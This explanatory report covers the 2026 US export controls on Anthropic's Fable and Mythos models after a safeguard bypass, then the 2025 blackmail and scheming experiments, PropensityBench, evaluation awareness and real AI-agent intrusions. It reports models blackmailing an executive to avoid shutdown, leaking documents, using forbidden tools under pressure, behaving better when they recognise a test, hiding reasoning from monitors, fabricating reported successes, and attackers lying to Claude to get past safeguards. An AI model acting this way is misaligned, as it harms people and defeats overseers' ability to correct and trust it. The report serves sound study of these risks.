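Lutnick partly eased the controls on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The partners were US companies and government agencies on an attached list, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised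 to look for and address security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Access began to return on 1 July.

### How export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world.

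The letter relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover people inside the United States. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that model weights fit this definition best. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and ordinary customers only send prompts and receive text, so a control on the weights alone would mostly affect the company's foreign employees.

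Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release of technology stretches the term considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The regulations also exclude object code, the compiled form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

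Commerce could answer that customers do take something away, because a rival can ask a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers count as controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That theory would support a control on dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the idea that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

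The choice of law also affected who lost access. According to iTnews, the letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The regulation Lutnick cited covers such users in a defined list of countries, but his order applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer.

### What the government had seen

Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. This was mainly evidence about the safeguards, but it was also evidence about capability, since it set a minimum for what a user could get the public version to do.

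The government considered the finding grave. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who publicly explained the decision, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein reports, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later supported this with tests described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

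These results come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) offers some independent support, mentioning a security researcher who saw the Amazon work and considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. The tests also repeated only what was in Amazon's report, and someone who spent longer with the same technique might have got further. An outside tester would most need to check Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities that set Mythos apart.

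The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but no other account of CAISI's verdict is public. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and when members asked who had carried it out, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If both accounts are accurate, CAISI evaluated the risks for the government and also concluded that the safeguards the government had found inadequate on 12 June were strong. CAISI may have reached that conclusion only during the shutdown, in which case Commerce acted before its own experts had finished assessing the safeguards.

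The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for what was missing from the public record. They wanted to know:

- which technical evaluations and red-team reports lay behind the order;
- what facts supported the claim about military intelligence;
- whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard;
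- what Anthropic would have to do to have the controls lifted.

Commerce never published the evidence needed to answer the first three questions, although Congress may have received some of it privately. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls partly answer the last question, but only after the fact.

Hoefer also mentions a report that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter. If true, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's discovery of a way past Fable 5's filters does not explain this. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was protected by limiting access to vetted partners, and Amazon's finding gave no new reason to distrust them.

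### Why access control was the right kind of instrument

Amazon's finding pointed to a risk of misuse, because a person might use the bypass to get help with hacking. Restricting access is a measure against misuse, so the government chose the right general type of policy instrument for this evidence.

Access control also has some advantages over a repair. It works immediately, before anyone understands how serious a bypass is, and it stops even undiscovered bypasses, because a person without access cannot use any of them. Anthropic could withdraw both models within hours and restore them later because they ran on servers that it or its cloud partners operated. The government could not have cut off access to a model whose weights anyone could download.

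An access rule works only if the provider can tell its users apart. Anthropic could do this for the Glasswing partners, whom it had vetted one by one, but not for the general public. The rule also becomes less useful as competitors catch up. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* advises readers to assume that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind. Access rules for customers also don't cover agents that developers run themselves, such as the GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

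The episode ended with Anthropic training a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This directly lowered the chance of an attacker getting past the safeguards, which was the concern Amazon's finding had raised. Programmers now get more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but that is a much smaller burden than losing the model. The classifier would have been the better first step if Anthropic and the government had agreed on it before 12 June. They disagree about why they did not reach that agreement.

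### Why the scope was wrong

A provider can infer little about a user's intentions from their nationality. An American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence service can buy or steal an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, a security engineer at a German hospital would have lost access to Fable 5, while an American member of a ransomware gang would have kept it. In practice, the shutdown stopped attackers from using the model only by cutting off every user.

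Those users included people trying to repair software. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from the partners it had selected for defensive work, and they did not begin to regain access for two weeks. On 14 June, security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120 signatories, and iTnews says they included security leaders from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all.

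That last argument is too strong, because it assumes that Anthropic was right about how little the bypass added. The disagreement is about the added chance of success, the last term in the misuse calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a company with the help of GPT-5.5, and the same 30% with a jailbroken Fable 5. The added chance is then zero, so withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent nothing, however skilled the model is. If the bypass had instead unlocked Mythos-level skill and raised the hacker's chance to 60%, the added chance would be 30 percentage points, and a shutdown would be much easier to defend.

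Hoefer describes two theories of control that differ on whether this comparison matters. Under the incremental-risk theory, a government should restrict a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under the capability-based theory, a dangerous ability justifies restriction whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence relied on the first theory. The second is easier to administer because officials need not track every rival model, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that someone could call sensitive.

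The government did not apply the second theory consistently either. Rozenshtein writes that it reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. That made people suspicious of its motives. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. No public evidence establishes the motive. A published comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would have helped by showing whether the government had a technical reason to treat them differently.

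A narrower order could have covered only Fable 5, left the vetted partners alone, and set a deadline for a repair that CAISI would then test. The letter of 26 June moved towards this by listing trusted organisations and disregarding the nationality of their staff. An organisation's record and security practices are better evidence of the risk of misuse than its employees' nationality.

### The case for acting within hours

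Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and a working bypass can spread much faster. If officials believed on 12 June that anyone might soon be able to turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, waiting for a complete evaluation would have been reckless. Restricting access unnecessarily would also do less lasting harm than acting too late, because Anthropic can restore access, as it did, but nobody can recall stolen data or a capability that a rival has already copied. Hoefer considers this the best argument for the capability-based view and thinks the view's critics dismiss it too easily.

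The official's remark to Axios about hardening the government's own systems supports a short delay. If agencies could repair their weak points within a few weeks, keeping a hacking tool away from the public for those weeks would do some good, even if rivals were only months behind. That benefit would not justify an order lasting "until further notice", the wording of the letter reproduced in News Times (2026). Defenders also needed the strongest available tools to make those repairs, which was a reason to leave Mythos 5 with its vetted users.

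The critics are right that stopping a product quickly has drawbacks too. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column by William Reinsch for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two ways officials can get such decisions wrong. They can control too little, so that adversaries obtain the technology, or too much, so that American companies lose revenue and buyers turn to foreign suppliers, who grow stronger. Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, lists earlier American controls that had the second effect, including those on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

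James Lewis, writing for CEPA, another Washington think tank, thinks the Anthropic order had this result. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and that China has announced programmes that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. He therefore thinks the order could deny an adversary little. He also expects European and Asian customers to look for suppliers whose products an American official cannot switch off overnight, such as Chinese companies that publish their weights. If he is right, some demand will move to models that access controls cannot restrict.

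Reinsch is more sympathetic to the government's position than Lewis is, but he doubts that technical repairs will settle the matter, because no fix is permanent. That is true of any classifier, including the new one for Fable 5. Repairs can still help, because a filter that makes each bypass slow and difficult to find reduces the number of attackers who succeed, even if a few always do. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a standard of perfect resistance would stop every company from releasing a model.

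The government had a reasonable argument for a brief pause while it checked Amazon's finding. Its argument for a worldwide order with no end date was much weaker, and the government never published evidence that would have justified such an order.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners at first. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied, limiting the first release to "a small group of trusted partners" (NDTV Profit, 2026), but said it did not believe that this kind of government access process "should become the long-term default".

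The request suited the evidence better than the order to Anthropic did. It came before general release, so nobody lost a tool they were already using, and it sorted users by organisation. It also resembled Anthropic's voluntary limits on Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start. Anthropic has kept that approach. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

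OpenAI's objection has some merit. A staged release is useful while defenders are repairing flaws that the model helps them find. If nobody says when that period ends, officials decide indefinitely which companies may buy the best models, and the favoured companies gain an advantage unrelated to safety. The request was also less voluntary than it looked, because it came while a competitor's models were offline. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework.

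He also called the controls on Anthropic a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. No such standard existed in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, with four questions to ask about each new technique:

1. How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
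2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
4. How easily could someone else find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first question and low on the second. The government's description of a cyberweapon implies much higher scores on both. The first question restates the incremental-risk theory, so a government that holds the capability-based view would reject the scale from the start. The companies drafting the scale sell the models that would be scored, which is a good reason for CAISI to do the scoring.

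## The blackmail and scheming experiments of 2025

The export order of June 2026 was a response to what people might do with a model. A year earlier, researchers were testing what models do when nobody asks them for anything harmful. In the best-known experiment, models with access to a fictional company's email threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled their shutdown. Researchers use experiments like this to look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers and users did not intend.

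### How the blackmail test worked

Anthropic first reported blackmail in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the set-up. The model worked inside a fictional company and could read the company's internal email. The messages revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail.

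In June 2025, Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers in a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. The main scenario, as reported by VentureBeat, went like this:

1. The researchers gave the model access to a company's email and let it act without supervision.
2. In the email, the model found evidence that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair.
3. It also learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day.
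4. The researchers recorded what it did next.

In one run, Claude told Johnson that it would send details of the affair to the board and others unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but a chart caption in VentureBeat's article gives a range of 65% to 96%, so some of the other models probably scored lower.

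The researchers varied the story to find out what set off the behaviour. A threat of replacement was enough by itself, even when the replacement would pursue the same goals. A conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction was also enough. In a separate scenario set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when such a conflict arose, even with no threat to the model. In the most extreme version, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in a server room. Most models did so in at least some runs, though Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

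When the researchers told models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% but was still 37%.

The researchers also asked models to judge whether they were in a test or a real deployment. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that recognising a test makes a model behave better, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the runs to the two groups. Reasoning that was already heading towards blackmail might have led the model to describe the situation as real. Asking the question may also have changed the behaviour, since both rates are far below the 96% measured without it.

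### What a 96% blackmail rate measures

At a rate of 96%, a model placed in this situation 100 times would threaten the executive about 96 times. The rate is evidence of propensity because nobody told the model to blackmail anyone and it could have done something else. It provides little evidence about capability, since writing a threatening email takes hardly any skill.

The blackmail rate estimates one factor in the rogue-AI product, the chance that the model acts, for one extreme kind of tempting situation. The study did not measure how often such situations arise, so the rate does not forecast how often agents will blackmail people at work. If one run in ten million put an agent in this position (an invented figure), a hundred million runs would produce about ten such situations and nine or ten threats. At one in a thousand, the same number of runs would produce 96,000 threats.

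The rate might also be lower in practice. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", but an agent in a real company could usually appeal to a manager or find another way to meet its goal. They had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that permission barriers generally kept the systems of the time from doing this kind of harm.

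### PropensityBench: a forbidden tool and rising pressure

The blackmail test used only a few scenarios, whereas *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., November 2025) tested models on 979, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. It ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses, threats to the agent's own survival and assurances that nobody was checking its actions.

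Each scenario gave the agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explicitly banned the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. Because the tools were simulations, the researchers could study what a model would do with an ability it did not yet have. For example, a model with no skill in biology could still choose a tool that simulated a dangerous biological technique.

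Each time the agent used the safe tool correctly, it got an error message and an explanation that the fault lay in the system behind the tool. If the agent did not use the harmful tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, which eventually came from senior executives or the board. It could take up to 12 turns after each message, or declare that it was giving up and go straight to the next one. The model failed a scenario if it used the harmful tool at any point.

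| Model | Failed with no pressure | Failed by full pressure | Failed by full pressure, harmful tool given a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

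For the last column, the researchers renamed a tool in one scenario from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still banned it by name and described the harm. The average failure rate rose by 17 percentage points, which suggests that several models were responding partly to alarming words rather than to the described consequences.

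Models' answers about the rules did not predict their behavior. In more than 99% of cases, models answered correctly that the harmful tool was off limits. Failure rates also had only a weak correlation, about 0.10, with general ability as measured by scores on a popular chatbot ranking. Twelve models are a small sample, but the result is evidence against assuming that more capable models will behave better under pressure.

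These rates have a similar weakness to the blackmail rates, because an agent could complete its task only by breaking the rules. The agent could acceptably give up instead, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the pressure levels. Longer runs also gave models more chances to fail, so repetition may explain part of the rise. Pressure probably also mattered, since for some models more than 90% of harmful calls came immediately after a new message.

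### A formal model of propensity

Failure rates like these depend heavily on which scenarios the testers choose. A better measure would describe the model itself well enough to predict what it does in new situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, published in February 2026, proposes such a measure.

With a capability, more is better, so a stronger model is always at least as likely to succeed at a task. Propensities are different because a model can have too much of one or too little. An agent that never stops to ask permission is dangerous, and one that asks before every step is useless. The paper therefore gives each task an "ideal band", a range of the propensity within which a model will probably do well:

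*P(θ) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))*

Here *θ* is the model's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band. The function *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)* rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter *a* sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band.

For example, a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The paper places the band for this choice between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With *a* = 1.65, a model at −1, the middle of the band, always chooses correctly. A model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and one at 2 about 17%.

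The researchers estimated a model's propensity by giving it many tasks with different bands and finding the value of *θ* that best explained its successes and failures. They also told models to be more or less risk-averse, introverted and so on. In most cases, the correlation between the instructions and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. A company that deploys a model can therefore shift its tendencies through instructions alone, and test results under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

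The researchers then tried to predict which questions models would answer correctly on six ordinary benchmarks. Adding propensities to a prediction based on capabilities improved it slightly on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar benchmarks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody has yet shown that propensity scores predict blackmail. But testing whether a measurement improves predictions is the right kind of check, and the 96% figure has not passed a similar one.

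### When a model recognises the test

Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a model might behave well in a staged test only because it had recognised the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, found evidence of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises their counterfactual tests, which compared models' behaviour with and without reasoning about being evaluated. This reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. Part of the improvement measured after training models not to scheme may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

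Research in 2026 has complicated this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports mixed evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. It cites one study in which such awareness made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety benchmark, and another in which models were better at spotting safety tests than capability tests. If these findings hold generally, evaluation awareness distorts propensity evidence more than capability evidence.

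Testers often check whether a model is aware of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about the test, but this method can miss that awareness. In another experiment that the paper cites, researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models are more likely to comply with a request when they treat the exercise as a test of their capabilities. An overall count of how often models mention being tested would miss this effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated, so a model that looks unaware by one measure may look aware by another. It recommends rewriting test questions to resemble ordinary use and adding harmless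 versions as controls.

Making tests more realistic is an obvious remedy, but realism is hard to measure. *SchemeArena* (2026), a large collection of scheming tests, had a language model rate 200 of its scenarios for realism, and they averaged 3.21 out of 4. The rating shows that the scenarios make sense to one model, but not whether the models under test would mistake them for real work.

The extreme scenarios in these experiments therefore make harmful behaviour look more common than it would be in ordinary use, but it looks rarer when models recognise that they are being tested. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

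### One result, two readings

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht calls this kind of dispute a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can look like either animal. When a test shows that a model does something under certain conditions, people who already worry about the behaviour focus on the fact that the model did it, while others answer that it did so only because someone set it up to. Leicht thinks the first group misses that testers can often draw out a dangerous ability simply because models have become more capable in general, and the second misses that users also give models strange instructions in real life.

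Leicht argues that such results make poor triggers for regulation. If a law banned the release of models above some level of scheming, one side would say that a model had crossed the threshold as soon as a test produced the behaviour, and the other would call the test a toy example. He proposes relying more on propensity tests, which leave less room to object that the testers asked for the bad behaviour. The blackmail study, which his essay does not discuss, shows that this remedy works only in part. The testers had not asked for blackmail, so critics objected instead that the test had left the model few other options.

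*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a scientific version of this objection. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers reported remarkable successes until one of them, Herb Terrace, went through his recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

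Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming research. Much of it, they say, relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires. In their view, a model with conflicting instructions may simply waver between them, as it might if it were told to recommend one dessert but given reasons to prefer another, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity. They note that, by the researchers' own account, the scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They conclude that the study shows models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how often they would.

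*PropensityBench*, which appeared four months later, meets some of these demands. It compares behaviour with and without pressure, and with alarming and harmless names for the same tool, but it cannot show how common such dilemmas are. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) raises the related worry that experiments may reveal only abilities that can be deliberately drawn out, and instead searches for scheming incidents outside the laboratory.

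Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour when playing a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves at home. The comparison is a good reason not to conclude that Claude wants to survive. It is less reassuring about an agent connected to a real email account, because a threat sent as part of a role would still reach a real person. The critics accept that the danger deserves attention and say that is why they want better experiments.

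### David Sacks and the 200 prompts

The sharpest political criticism came from David Sacks, who later defended the export order against Anthropic. In October 2025, when he was the White House AI czar, he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. About a year after the blackmail study, he called it "irresponsible" in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He made three arguments:

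- The researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail.
- The model was following instructions, in a situation where blackmail was the only logical result.
- Nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since.

Lynch had already said something very close to the first of these. According to a post quoted in the online discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he said that the team went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and that he was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other frontier model they tried.

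That second remark answers part of Sacks's criticism. If researchers keep revising a story until Claude resorts to blackmail, Claude's high rate partly reflects their persistence. But they had not tuned the story to GPT-4.1 or Grok, which still blackmailed in 80% of runs. Those results are not a fully independent check, because developers train their models on similar material, but they make it unlikely that the researchers had merely found a quirk of Claude.

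The number of attempts researchers need to build a scenario that draws out a harmful behaviour is also useful evidence. *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests timing how long people take to draw out the behaviour, as a rough guide to how likely it is in real use. A scenario that took 200 attempts to build is probably less common than one that a tester finds on the first day. If researchers routinely published the number of attempts, readers would have some idea of how common such scenarios are in real use, which the blackmail rate does not measure.

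Sacks's claim that the model was following instructions is hard to reconcile with the 37% result, because in those runs the researchers had told models not to use personal affairs as leverage. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training. Sacks was more accurate about the lack of alternatives, and the researchers had made a similar point.

The lack of real cases is some evidence that such situations are rare, or that permissions and monitoring prevent them. It does not show that agents act harmfully only in staged scenarios, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic later broke into other organisations' systems.

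Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had fixed the blackmail behaviour. *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company retrained Claude on stories about AI behaving admirably and taught it why some actions were better than others. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that alignment training can make a model less likely to behave this way. But the blackmail story had been in the news for almost a year, and a model may have learned to recognise it, so a convincing check would use new scenarios. Rogelberg also reports a March 2026 study in which seven models deceived people or disabled shutdown controls to save another AI agent, so retraining against one story may leave related behaviour in place.

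### What people used the experiments to ask for

The first prominent political use of such a test came before the 16-model study, on 5 June 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an internal one in a guest essay for *The New York Times*. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for ten years.

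The test also came up at a U.S. House hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Zvi reports in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about Claude's attempt to blackmail an engineer. The hearing was meant to be about competition with China, but another member opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army.

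The researchers themselves made the most specific proposals. The table shows which part of the rogue-AI product each proposal would affect.

| Proposal | Who made it | Chance it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules for developers | Amodei | None directly; improves the estimates |
| Propensity tests before a frontier model is deployed | Sehwag and colleagues | The model acts, if a bad result leads to retraining or delay |
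| Care in giving agents specific goals | The blackmail study's researchers | Tempting situation |
| Access only to the information an agent needs | The blackmail study's researchers | Tempting situation; the action succeeds |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | The blackmail study's researchers | Nobody stops it |
| Monitors that look for worrying reasoning | The blackmail study's researchers | Nobody stops it |

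Some public accounts of the experiments have been inaccurate. On Fox Business, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, said that every model had "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter. In the blackmail scenario, however, the researchers had given the models access to the email, and the models misused information they were allowed to see. Stronger security would stop the break-ins Atkins described, but preventing the misuse in the study would require giving the agent less access. For example, an agent that schedules meetings does not need to read an executive's private messages.

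### Why permissions and monitoring fit better than customer checks

Like filters for dangerous biology, limits on permissions are useful even if the measured rates are badly wrong. Suppose agents encounter 100 situations like the one in the study over a year. They would attempt blackmail 96 times at a rate of 96%, and six or seven times at 6.5%. If a person had to approve every message to an executive and caught nine in ten threats, about ten would get through at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. A legislator would need to know the true rate only to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and whether the checking was worthwhile.

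Monitoring has similar advantages, though it should not rely only on what a model writes about its reasoning. In the blackmail study, models often stated their plans openly. GPT-4.5 wrote that its best move was to exploit the executive's personal situation. But Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well written reasoning reflects what produced an answer. In one experiment they cite, models whose reasoning was monitored during training learned to hide their intentions. A monitor that also checks outgoing messages and tool calls could still detect harmful actions when the written reasoning doesn't reveal them.

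The experiments also support testing agents in conditions close to their real work, with ordinary tool names, the permissions they will have in use, and the option of asking a person for help. In *PropensityBench*, models that knew the rules broke them anyway, so a questionnaire is not enough. A legal pass mark, such as a maximum blackmail rate of 1%, would be harder to defend, because developers could train their models to pass a known test and each side would dispute whether the scenario was fair. Requiring developers to run such tests, publish the full set-up and report the results would be more useful.

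Customer checks would have made no difference in the blackmail scenario, because the fictional company was a legitimate business and nobody there wanted the executive blackmailed.

Controls on advanced chips, a common proposal in debates about China, are nearly as poor a match. They affect who can train and run powerful models, but models from several American companies resorted to blackmail at rates at least as high as DeepSeek-R1's. Chip controls might lower the chance that a harmful action succeeds if they slowed the development of more capable agents. That argument would have to rest on capability evidence, because the blackmail required only access to an inbox and the ability to write an email.

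## Three intrusions by AI agents and who, if anyone, ordered them

The blackmail experiments took place in fictional companies, but between September 2025 and July 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations in at least three cases. Hackers working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to attack targets they had picked, in a campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 under the label GTG-1002. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

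The agents in these cases had broadly similar skills, but people had asked them to do very different things. The right remedy depends on what each agent was asked to do.

### The spies who used Claude

Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described GTG-1002 to two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025. His statement is in the same file as *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (Hansen, 2025), by a Google vice president. Graham said Anthropic had high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party was responsible. The company based this on the hidden network behind the accounts, the choice of targets, and the operators' hours, which matched the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

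The group built its system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and went after roughly 30 governments and companies. According to Graham's statement, the work went like this:

1. A human operator entered a target.
2. Claude surveyed the target's systems, often several targets at once, and reported back.
3. The operators reviewed the results and decided what to do next.
4. Claude searched for weak points, mostly with security tools that defenders also use.
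5. With the operators' approval, Claude tried to break in and to find and copy sensitive information.
6. Claude sorted what it had taken by intelligence value and wrote a summary for the operators.

Most of the attempts failed, but a few succeeded. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks, and Anthropic preliminarily estimated that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. Claude also invented passwords and reported successes that had not happened, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its claims. It used no attack techniques that were new to security experts.

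Anthropic had safeguards against this kind of work. The attackers got round them partly by lying to Claude, in some cases claiming to be testing a client's defences. They also spread the work over many accounts, so each request looked harmless by itself. Anthropic's detection systems picked up the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities. All these figures come from Anthropic.

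### Doing the work and choosing the target

Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Cybersecurity Dive quoted the phrase in an article about a letter from Senators Joni Ernst and Maggie Hassan to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The senators wrote about "foreign adversaries deploying autonomous AI systems". Graham told the House that the campaign was "highly autonomous" but "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points.

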